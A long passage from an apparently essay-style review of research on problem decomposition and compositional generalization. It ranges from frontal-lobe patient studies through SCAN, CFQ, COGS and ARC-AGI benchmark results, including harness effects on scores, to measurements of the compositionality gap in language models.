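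Scores on the redesigned test also correlated strongly with the Culture Fair, a standard test of fluid intelligence. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017), a summary from Duncan's institute, suggests that such tests "primarily measure cognitive segmentation ability". "Primarily" goes beyond the evidence, because working-memory capacity also correlates highly with fluid intelligence. Tsukahara and Engle (2021) note that this correlation has offered a compelling explanation of why people differ in fluid intelligence. An experiment that removes the load on memory can show that splitting problems poorly is enough to cause failure, but not how much memory contributes to scores on ordinary tests, which keep that load.

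O'Brien and colleagues gave both layouts to 115 children aged 6 to 10 at four Irish primary schools. The children, too, did better when the parts were separate, but those with low fluid intelligence gained no more than the rest. If Duncan is right that poor splitting holds them back, they should have gained the most. Perhaps nearly all children of this age split problems poorly and so had room to improve. The experimenters had shown every child how to work through practice problems one feature at a time, so knowing the method doesn't seem to be enough to apply it.

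Both experiments involve a simple kind of decomposition, because the flag, the tail and the hat are all on the page and the solver only has to attend to them in turn. The doctor organising a drug trial abroad, by contrast, has to think of an import licence that nothing in front of her mentions. Duncan's account has also broadened. *Integrated intelligence from distributed brain activity* (Duncan, Assem and Shashidhara, 2020) describes the core process behind fluid intelligence as focus and integration, which includes composition as well as decomposition.

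Differences between people are an imperfect guide to what all people share. Nearly everyone who takes a matrix test can speak, recognise faces and learn a trade. If they all had an ability equally, it would explain none of the variation in their scores, no matter how much their general capability depended on it.

### Why people bother with subgoals

Someone who can split a problem still has to decide where to split it. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the resulting plan much worse.

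Suppose a visitor wants to walk from her hotel to a museum. She could compare every route on the map, which takes 30 minutes and finds the shortest walk. Or she could head for the cathedral and work out the rest from there, which takes 5 minutes of planning but makes the walk 6 minutes longer. For a single visit, the cathedral is a good subgoal because it saves 25 minutes of planning and adds only 6 minutes of walking. If she makes the same walk every day for a week, it adds 42 minutes of walking, so comparing every route would be better.

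Correa and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to 11,117 tasks of finding a route through a network of connected points. It justified several rules of thumb that other researchers had proposed for choosing subgoals. They then studied 806 people on 30 randomly chosen networks. People's choices fitted this account better than two rival ones, but they fitted best with a simple rule that the account justifies, which is to choose points that lie on many of the shortest routes, such as the main bridge in a city.

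On Correa's account, people decompose problems because thinking takes them a lot of time and effort. Like the case of the brute-force puzzle solver, this account therefore supports the necessity reading only for problems too large to search directly. Machines may still split problems much as people do. *Learning to Decompose* reports that neural networks develop human-like preferences for certain subgoals when they learn to find routes through graphs. The researchers had already laid out the possible moves in these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about how people split a problem that nobody has mapped.

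### Patients who knew the plan

Some people with damage to the frontal lobes do well on psychological tests but badly in everyday life. *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* notes that standard tests rarely require people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes, so they can miss the problem. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) gave two longer tests to three patients whose head injuries had damaged the frontal lobes.

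In the Six Elements Test, the patient receives materials for six simple jobs and has to attempt all of them, knowing that there isn't enough time to finish. One later version, which *The Behavioral and Cognitive Executive Disorders of Stroke* describes, has two sets each of picture naming, arithmetic and dictation. Rules limit the order of the jobs, and nothing in the room signals when to switch. The Multiple Errands Test poses a similar problem in a shopping area, where the patient has to buy a few things, find out some information and be in a certain place at a certain time, while obeying rules such as not entering a shop without buying anything.

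All three patients scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. Two also did well on various other tests of frontal-lobe function, though *Neuropsychology, social cognition and global functioning among bipolar, schizophrenic patients* incorrectly reports that all three did. Yet all three had severe difficulty with both new tests, which each lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Typically they spent too long on one job. According to *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression*, frontal patients who take the Six Elements Test can explain that they are supposed to switch between jobs, but they switch less than healthy people do and break more rules.

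Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not bring it back to mind after a delay unless something in the situation prompted them.

This looks like a failure of execution, because the experimenters had already split the work into easy parts and the patients knew what the parts were. The patients did have to make their own schedule, so poor planning could have contributed. However, an abstract in *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* attributes another group's poor performance to execution rather than planning. These patients, who had damage to the left frontal lobe, did badly on a modified Six Elements Test because they broke its rules while they worked.

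If Shallice and Burgess's patients were still good at splitting new problems, they are a counterexample to the claim that this skill is enough for general capability. But ordinary intelligence tests partly measure vocabulary and other learned knowledge, which survive frontal damage better than fluid intelligence does. A patient can therefore keep a high IQ while losing much of the ability to solve new problems, and that loss might explain why these patients did badly on the errands.

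### Allowing for lost fluid intelligence

Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, tested this explanation on 44 patients with frontal damage. Before their injuries, the patients had an estimated average IQ of 110, about the same as a healthy comparison group. After the injuries, they averaged 91 on the Culture Fair, against 104 for the healthy group, so many of the patients had lost fluid intelligence.

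Roca and colleagues then compared people's scores on other tests with their scores on the Culture Fair. If an injury harms performance only by lowering fluid intelligence, a patient who scores 90 on the Culture Fair should do as well on the other tests as a healthy person who scores 90. If the patient does worse, the injury has done some further damage. The table shows the eight tests on which patients did significantly worse before adjusting for Culture Fair scores. A smaller group of 21 patients took the last six, with a new comparison group of 25.

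| Test | What the person does | Patients' average | Healthy average | Significant gap after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes | 12.9 errors | 8.0 errors | No |
| Verbal Fluency | List words that begin with given letters | 34 words | 42 words | No |
| Iowa Gambling | Learn which decks of cards pay off over time | 1.2 more risky choices than safe ones | 13.8 more safe choices than risky ones | No |
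| Go–No go | Tap once after one tap, do nothing after two | 2.5 out of 3 | 2.9 out of 3 | Yes |
| Proverbs | Explain what a proverb means | 1.8 out of 3 | 2.7 out of 3 | Yes |
| Hayling | Finish a sentence with an unrelated word | 3.9 out of 6 | 5.0 out of 6 | Yes |
| Hotel Task | Divide 15 minutes among five jobs | 585 seconds from the ideal | 319 seconds from the ideal | Yes |
| Faux Pas | Spot tactless remarks in stories | 17.5 out of 20 | 19.1 out of 20 | Yes |

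The Hotel Task is based on the Six Elements Test. The participant has to spend some time on each of five hotel jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading, and press a button to open and close the garage doors at set times. The clock is covered, so checking the time takes a deliberate act. The ideal is three minutes on each job, and someone who spent the whole session on one job would be 24 minutes off in total. The patients were nearly 10 minutes off on average, almost twice as far as the healthy group, and lower fluid intelligence did not account for the difference.

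This is the best evidence here that staying on task can fail separately from solving new problems. Duncan, a co-author, concludes in *The Structure of Cognition* (2013) that fluid intelligence explains some but not all of the deficits on tests of this kind. But the remaining deficits don't all involve long tasks, since explaining a proverb takes a few seconds. Roca and colleagues tentatively suggest that the five tests may all require switching between contexts, such as from the current task to the overall schedule. The patients with the largest remaining deficits tended to have damage at the front of the right frontal lobe. This may mean that a single impaired ability causes the deficits, or only that several abilities depend on neighbouring tissue.

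The adjustment also removes only the loss of fluid intelligence that the Culture Fair detects. If the test is an imperfect measure, some of the patients' loss will remain in the results and look like a separate deficit. The Hotel Task correlated only 0.25 with the Culture Fair. This may be because the two abilities are largely separate, or because a single 15-minute session is a poor measure of how well someone divides their time.

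Other patients have had different results on some of these tests. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients still did worse on verbal fluency after the same kind of adjustment. Patients with damage on the left side of the brain did worst, and few of Roca's patients had much damage to the areas on that side most involved in speech.

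Experiments on healthy people suggest that the abilities to solve problems and to stay on task overlap. Psychologists call it goal neglect when someone can repeat a rule but doesn't act on it, as happened with the frontal patients. In healthy people, it is more common among those with low fluid intelligence and in tasks with more rules. Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, similarly found that adding rules to a task made people with lower fluid intelligence do worse, even though the rules were independent and only one applied at a time. Keeping to the current part of a task may therefore draw on the same control of attention as picking out one feature of a matrix problem. Even if the two abilities overlap in this way, an injury could impair one and not the other.

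### How far the cases carry

Three patients are enough to show that someone can score well on intelligence tests and fail at simple errands, but not how often this happens, especially since researchers picked them because their everyday difficulties were so puzzling. To show that the two abilities are fully separate, researchers would also need to find people who solve new problems badly but divide their time well. Roca compared group averages and did not look for such people. Inferring how a healthy mind works from an injured one is also hard, since damage may affect several abilities at once and the rest of the brain may adapt over the following years.

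Conclusions about machines drawn from these patients are even less certain. A language model can have its instructions in its context throughout a task, whereas the patients had to remember what they intended to do without a reminder. Language models also lose track during long tasks, but perhaps for different reasons.

In 2002, Tom Manly and colleagues introduced the Hotel Task and played occasional tones to brain-injured patients while they worked on it. The tones gave no information about what to do next, but they helped the patients remember their overall goal. A harness can interrupt a model in much the same way, so a tester has to control and report the prompts the harness supplies.

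## Benchmarks that test new combinations of known parts

Many tests of compositional generalization rely on the researcher's ability to choose every example a neural network sees in training. The researcher trains the network on a set of parts and some of their combinations, then tests it on combinations that were missing from the training data. A network that has learned the parts and how they combine should do about as well on the new combinations as on the familiar ones.

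### A new verb and a longer command

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that a neural network has to turn into sequences of actions. For example, in the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", "walk around left" means turning left and taking a step, four times over, and "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping. Because of "after", the walking comes first, so the right answer is LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. The language has only 13 words, and anyone who knows them can work out every command.

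Lake and Baroni tested recurrent neural networks, which read one word at a time and were then the leading tool for machine translation. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. When the networks trained only on commands that need up to 22 actions and were tested on commands that need between 24 and 48, the best one scored 20.8%. Telling that network how long each answer should be raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point explained only part of the failure.

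The networks did even worse with "jump", which they saw in training only by itself, though they saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. A person in that position could obey "jump twice" immediately, but the best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. When "turn left" was the command seen only by itself, the best score was 90.3%, probably because the networks had already seen the left-turn action in other commands, such as "walk left". After training on eight of the longer "jump" commands, a network got 38.3% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4%.

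Even a network that had passed the "turn left" test could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the simpler "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni concluded that their networks could recombine familiar pieces but had not learned the rules.

SCAN tests composition much more than decomposition. Spaces mark the parts of each command, and "and" or "after" shows where to divide a long one, so the network has little to discover about how to split the problem. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also questioned how well SCAN tests generalization. It proposed the reverse task, recovering the command from the actions, and networks that did well on SCAN didn't necessarily do well on the reverse task.

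### Measuring how new a combination is

Lake and Baroni chose by hand which commands to leave out. Keysers and colleagues wanted to measure how much the combinations in a test differ from those in training. Their paper *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) introduced Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), in which a network translates questions about films into database queries. One question is "Which art director of Stepping Sisters 1932 was a parent of Imre Sándorházi?" A program generated the questions from rules and recorded which rules it used for each. The paper calls the individual words and rules "atoms" and the combinations of rules "compounds".

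Suppose the training set contains only "Who directed it?" and "Did Ann produce it?", in equal numbers, and the test set contains only "Who produced it?" and "Did Ann direct it?", also in equal numbers. Each verb and each type of question appears in half the questions in each set, but no combination of the two appears in both sets. The atom divergence is therefore 0 and the compound divergence is 1, the maximum. A random split of a large set of questions would make both divergences close to 0.

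Keysers and colleagues calculated compound divergence by adding up *p*^0.1 × *q*^0.9 over all the compounds and subtracting the total from 1, where *p* is a compound's share of the training set and *q* is its share of the test set. Because the exponent on *p* is small, even a few training examples of a compound in the test set can lower the divergence a lot. If the test set consisted entirely of one compound, the divergence would be 1 if that compound never appeared in training and 0.37 if it made up 1% of the training set.

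The hardest CFQ splits keep atom divergence low and maximize compound divergence, at about 0.7, according to *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021). Accuracy fell steeply as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy across splits, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the same pattern held for networks designed specifically to generalize compositionally.

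*COGS* (2020), by Kim and Linzen, applied the same idea to grammar. The network translates English sentences into a logical notation. Some of the tests use a familiar word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence when it was only a subject in training. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) compares this to filling in fixed templates. Other tests require a new structure, such as a phrase like "the cake on the plate" as a subject when such phrases were only objects in training. Kim and Linzen's networks did worse on new structures than on new roles for words.

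| Benchmark | What is new in the test | Accuracy on familiar kinds of combination | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, best networks | Longer action sequences | 99.8% | 20.8% |
| SCAN, best networks | The verb "jump" in longer commands | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| CFQ, a transformer | Compounds that are rare or absent in training | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| COGS, three networks | New roles for words and new structures | 96–99% | 16–35% |

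### How networks learned to pass

These results describe networks from 2017 to 2020, and some of the difficulty came from the tests. *ReCOGS* (2023) traced many of the worst failures on COGS to details of its logical notation unrelated to meaning. When the researchers rewrote the answers in an equivalent notation, even basic networks made progress on tests that had looked impossible. A network that can combine the meanings can therefore still fail such a test because of the form of the answer.

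Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Nature* in 2023 with a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a standard transformer on many tiny invented languages. For each language, they gave the network a few nonsense words and phrases with their meanings, then had it interpret a new phrase. Because the meanings changed from one language to the next, memorising them didn't help, and the network had to learn how to combine the parts it was given. On a similar test, people answered correctly about 81% of the time, and the network did about as well and made some of the same mistakes. The method also nearly eliminated errors on SCAN's test of a new verb and on the COGS tests that put familiar words in new roles. But it failed on SCAN's longer sequences and on the new structures in COGS.

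This result weakens Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument in practice. A network's design may not require it to be systematic, but training made this network systematic in the ways it was trained to be. The skill did not extend to longer or differently structured problems, though it probably would for someone who had grasped the rules.

*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues, who found that larger language models trained on tasks of this kind generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. Models that learned from examples in the prompt did improve with size, but smaller models trained on the task still beat them. Later, least-to-most prompting, which makes a model split a question into parts before answering it, nearly solved SCAN and CFQ.

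*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) tested ordinary networks on families of tasks built from shared modules. With more data and larger networks, they learned to handle new combinations, provided that the training tasks covered the range of possible combinations well enough. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that networks that classify images learned to generalize to new combinations from pictures of more combinations, but not from extra pictures of the same ones.

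Uselis and colleagues explain this by how networks represent images. If a network represents each picture as a set of numbers for its colour added to a set for its shape, it can work out a blue circle from a blue square plus a red circle minus a red square. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations, but 19 would be enough to work out the rest: red in all ten shapes, and a square in each of the other nine colours. They found that more varied training pushes networks towards this additive structure. Existing image models, trained on huge collections of pictures, did better than chance on new combinations but far from perfectly, so they may have learned the structure only in part.

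### Harder combinations in mathematics

Mathematical problems can have many more steps than a SCAN command. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on long multiplication, logic puzzles and a standard programming problem. Long multiplication consists of single-digit products, additions and carries, which children learn separately. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

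Dziri and colleagues also trained models on small multiplications. The models became nearly perfect on new problems of the same size but failed on larger ones. To find out why, the researchers drew each calculation as a network of steps and compared the test problems with the training data. Models were more likely to solve a problem if they had already seen pieces of its calculation. They could also get the first and last digits of an answer right while getting the middle wrong. The last digit needs little calculation. For example, 347 × 268 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 is 56. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from training rather than working through the whole procedure.

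Those scores are long out of date, and a current system can call a calculator. The method of comparing successes with the training data is still useful. But the experiment provides little evidence about decomposition, because the school procedure already divides the calculation into steps. The models failed to combine or carry out those steps.

*OMEGA* (2025) separates three kinds of generalization in mathematics. In exploratory problems, the model applies a familiar method to a larger or more complicated case. In compositional problems, it has to combine two methods that it has learned separately. Transformative problems require a new way of looking at the question, as when someone stops arranging dominoes on the mutilated checkerboard and starts counting colours. The researchers trained open models on some problems and tested them on others. Training improved exploratory generalization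 a lot, compositional generalization much less, and transformative generalization barely at all.

The results suggest that practising two methods doesn't automatically teach a model to combine them, which is the failure a compositionality gap measures. OMEGA comes closer to testing decomposition than SCAN does, because the model has to notice that a problem needs both methods. But its designers chose the methods in advance and trained the model on exactly those. The training results come from fairly small models from 2025, so they don't show how a leading model would do today.

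### Puzzles whose parts the solver has to find

Designers also choose the parts of Chollet's ARC puzzles, but they don't tell the solver which ones they used. Suppose a puzzle's hidden rule is that every shape falls to the bottom of the grid and changes colour according to how many holes it has. The solver has to discover from the examples that shapes, falling and counting holes matter, while the positions of the shapes don't. This tests decomposition as well as composition, although the parts are still ideas that almost everyone has.

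ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, includes puzzles where several rules apply at once or where one rule depends on another. Human volunteers with no training could solve all of its puzzles, but OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%. OpenAI itself reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and by November ARC Prize had recorded 95.8% for GPT-6.2.

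Smaller teams have caught up as well. ARC Prize runs a yearly competition on ARC-AGI-2 for systems that work offline, and the 2025 winner scored 24%. In December 2026, ARC Prize named Yi-Chia Chen the new winner with a score of 91.25% using open-source AI, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

These scores now give little support to any 2025 argument that AI systems could not recombine abstractions on unfamiliar puzzles. But these puzzles, like Duncan's matrix problems, present everything the solver needs at once.

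### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether a system can work out the rules and goal of a game by playing it. The system is given only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people playing for the first time. To score 100%, it must finish every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human standard. At launch, the best verified score for a leading model was about 0.5%.

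In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, depending on the harness. Under the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can continue from earlier work. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions.

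Changing the harness affects Astra's score more than changing its reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". It scored 34 points less with maximum effort under the Standard harness. Newer models show the same pattern. Most of the later scores below come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Fable 5.2's higher score comes from ARC Prize's own table, which apparently gives results with the adapter.

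| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Despite its Standard scores, Astra, at least, can probably work out how the harder games divide into parts, since it solved nearly everything when the adapter let it continue from its earlier reasoning. Its main problem under the Standard harness was probably deciding what to write down for later. In July, OpenAI reported a similar effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and compressing old context tripled its score. Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test, where, according to The Decoder, the harness discarded its reasoning after every action.

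Which score is fairer depends on what is being measured. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, and choosing what to remember seems to be part of general capability. The adapter is a better test of whether a model can split up an unfamiliar problem, because it removes some of the burden of keeping notes. Neither harness fully separates the two skills, since a model that divides a game well also has less to remember.

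### Watching a model split a game

A score can't show whether Astra solved the games by decomposing them, but some of its work is visible. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. One game is a maze with guards, some of whom patrol. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

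Astra found three problems inside a game it had never seen and checked that its combined model of them worked, which is almost textbook decomposition. But this is only one success, and nobody tested whether Astra's score would fall if it were prevented from dividing the game up. The example therefore can't establish that Astra needed decomposition to succeed.

Human players had no code to help them, but ARC Prize also compared them with Astra under the Provider Adapter harness. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. These results rule out the simplest alternative to decomposition, trying moves in the game until something works, but Astra could still have searched widely within its own reasoning, where trying a move uses no actions.

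People sometimes do part of the breakdown for the model. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema that makes a model identify the objects in a game, then write a program for how they behave. The model checks the program against the game so far and uses it to plan its moves. They reported 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. ARC Prize hasn't verified the result, and the harness reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score. If the result holds up, the model found the parts of each game, but people had decided how to divide the work of investigating it.

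Good results on static puzzles don't guarantee good results on interactive games. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Both models seem able to find and combine the parts of a puzzle when they can see all of it. They may be unable to explore, remember what they found or keep to a plan. The harness may also explain some of the difference, and the scoring penalises a model that reaches the goal slowly. Still, the comparison is some evidence against the sufficiency reading, unless its supporters count exploration and memory as further solved parts.

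### Practice on similar puzzles

A model can also do well on a test of novelty because it was trained on similar problems. ARC Prize keeps some puzzles private to guard against training on the test itself, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of puzzles like them. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

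Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, Witness, is a useful comparison because developers are less likely to have trained for it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning would expect this pattern from training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

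Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. A game with familiar mechanics may not test how a model handles new problems. With so few games, the lower score could also be due to something peculiar to that one game. A stronger test would keep the individual rules the same across many games and vary how familiar their combinations are, much as CFQ did for questions about films.

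Training on one kind of puzzle can also produce skill that doesn't carry over to other tasks. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is more than ten times o3's score in May 2025, yet o3 could write essays and programs. If ARC scores alone measured general capability, the tiny model would be the more capable of the two. A supporter of the sufficiency reading can still say that the model lacks solved parts for anything beyond coloured grids, but its score doesn't show whether its skill at splitting puzzles would transfer to other problems.

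ARC Prize doesn't treat Astra's near-perfect score as proof of AGI either. It points out that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, unlike most projects outside a computer. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just applications of known ones. A system that failed those tasks might be excellent at decomposing problems but lack what Heninger calls a new direction.

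## Measurements of the compositionality gap in language models

Researchers measure the compositionality gap using only problems whose parts a model can solve separately. Most use two-step questions, such as "When was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" The model has to identify the author, John Boyne, and then recall that he was born in 1971.

### Calculating the gap

Suppose a tester has 100 questions like this one. She asks the model who wrote each book and, separately, when each author was born, and it gets both right for 80 books. She then asks the full questions, and it answers 48 of those 80 correctly. The model has failed 32 of the 80 questions whose parts it could do, so its compositionality gap is 40%. The other 20 questions don't count, even if the model gets some of them right.

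A weaker model can have a smaller gap. A second model might answer both parts correctly for only 20 questions and get 16 of those whole questions right. Its gap would be 20%, half that of the first model, although it got only a third as many whole questions right.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, trace the measure of the compositionality gap to Ofir Press and colleagues. In 2022, Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models consistently failed two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, even though the models solved each step separately.

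The calculation assumes that a model that gets a part right once can do so again inside a longer question. *Composition Collapse* (2026) objects that one correct answer doesn't show this. A model might combine facts perfectly but recall any given fact only 80% of the time, depending on how the question is worded. Even after answering both parts correctly, it would recall both facts again in the full question only 64% of the time, so the test would measure a 36% gap that has nothing to do with composition. The paper's remedy is to count a part as solved only if the model's knowledge of it is stable. Most of the figures below come from tests without that check, so they probably overstate how often composition itself fails.

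### Model size and written reasoning

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested language models on 18 tasks, each made of two simpler ones. In one, the model has to find the opposite of a word and translate that opposite into Spanish, so "bogus" becomes "authentic" and then "auténtico". In others, it adds 100 to a number and doubles the result, or names a landmark's country and then that country's capital. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, with no explanation of the task.

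The 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, failed between 20% and 100% of the items whose parts it could do, depending on the task. Across the 18 tasks, how often it could do the parts did not correlate with how often it could also do the whole.

To compare more models, they used four of the tasks with 100 items each.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
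|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. The gap didn't shrink between the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the 405-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions. The reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, did better than similar models that answered immediately. Khandelwal and Pavlick are reluctant to say why o4-mini improved so much, because OpenAI has not published how it works.

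Some of the gap in the table may be closer to a failure of decomposition than of composition, because the examples don't state the steps. In the song task, one of the 18, a model sees "Heartbreak Hotel" paired with 1935 and has to infer that this is the year Elvis Presley was born, although a song title more naturally suggests a release date. A model that can't work out what the examples have in common will fail the full task even if it could easily combine the steps.

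The two researchers checked this by adding instructions such as "Add 100, multiply by 2." A clear gap remained, but it shrank faster as models grew or used written reasoning, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. They left the OpenAI models out of this check because those models' answers were harder to score, so the 18% for o4-mini comes only from prompts that don't name the steps. Its gap might be smaller with instructions.

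Their scoring could also count correct answers as failures, because it accepts only one exact answer and many words have several opposites. A model might give "authentic" as the opposite of "bogus" when asked for that alone, but use "genuine" in the full task and correctly translate it as "genuino". This would add to the measured gap even though the model had combined the steps.

Written reasoning doesn't reduce the gap on every kind of task. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested four audio models on finding the right segment of a recording, working out what question it contained and answering it. Telling the models to follow those steps in order raised the accuracy of all four on factual questions, by between 2 and 15 percentage points. On mathematical questions, it raised accuracy for two models and lowered it for the other two.

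### Right answers with no sign of the middle step

A model may answer a two-step question correctly without going through the steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the steps inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state at each layer into the words it most resembles. Suppose the model is given the film *Cape Fear* and must produce the year its director was born. If it identifies Martin Scorsese first, his name should become detectable at an earlier layer than 1942 does.

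In the task of translating opposites into Spanish, the middle step appeared in nearly every correct answer. The English opposite became detectable partway through the layers, before the Spanish word did. In the film task, almost no correct answer showed any trace of the director. Across all the tasks, 82% of examples showed either a strong trace of the middle step or hardly any. The researchers call the first mechanism compositional and the second direct.

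A trace of the middle step could be a by-product with no effect on the answer. To test this, researchers took an internal state from the model while it was translating the opposite of one word into German, and inserted it while the model was translating the opposite of another word into Spanish. The model became much less likely to give its original answer and more likely to give the Spanish for the first word's opposite. At least in that task, the middle step seems to help produce the answer. Inserting states in the same way had smaller effects in tasks that go from a product to its manufacturer and then to the company's chief executive or headquarters.

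Neither mechanism was clearly better. The strength of the trace explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. Some wrong answers also had a strong trace, so the model had found the middle step and still failed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies with the same result, in which a model's later layers often did not use a middle step that the model had correctly retrieved.

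A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. In some tasks, adding one fixed list to the representation of any input gives something close to the representation of the right answer. The better this worked for a task, the less sign there was of a middle step. It was the best predictor of which mechanism the model used, explaining 65% of the variation between tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that training has turned some two-step tasks into single steps for the model, and that it uses composition for the rest.

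When the model answers without a middle step, it completes a two-part task without, as far as anyone can detect, dividing it. This counts against the identity reading, on which general capability and skill at decomposition are the same thing. But the logit lens can miss a middle step that the model stores in a form unlike any word. A second method gave similar results, though it could miss such a step too. The finding hardly affects the necessity reading, which concerns tasks that nobody prepared the system for, because the training data probably contained a great deal about well-known film directors. The two researchers expect the compositional mechanism to cope better with new combinations, but they did not test this.

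### Ruling out shortcuts

A model can also answer the whole question correctly without working through its parts. For example, the answer to "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is the United States, because she was born in 1984 and that year's games were in Los Angeles. A model that has read thousands of articles connecting Johansson with the United States could give the right country without knowing when she was born or anything about the Olympics. Such answers make the gap look smaller than it is.

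Sohee Yang and colleagues built a set of questions to exclude such shortcuts, leaving out those whose subject and answer were likely to have appeared together in training. According to *Composition Collapse*, the models' success on these questions varied dramatically with the type of entity involved, even when they could state both facts. An average gap can therefore hide kinds of question on which a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The method also depends on knowing what was in the training data, which is so large that searching it thoroughly is very difficult.

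In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and a Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the pairs, the training also included a two-step question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so the models could learn how such questions work. The researchers then asked the models the two-step questions for the other 243 pairs.

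The models had learned the separate facts almost perfectly. They answered the two-step questions well when they could write out the reasoning first, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. Because the facts were invented, no model could have seen the answers before, so the measurement isolates the ability to combine facts unusually well.

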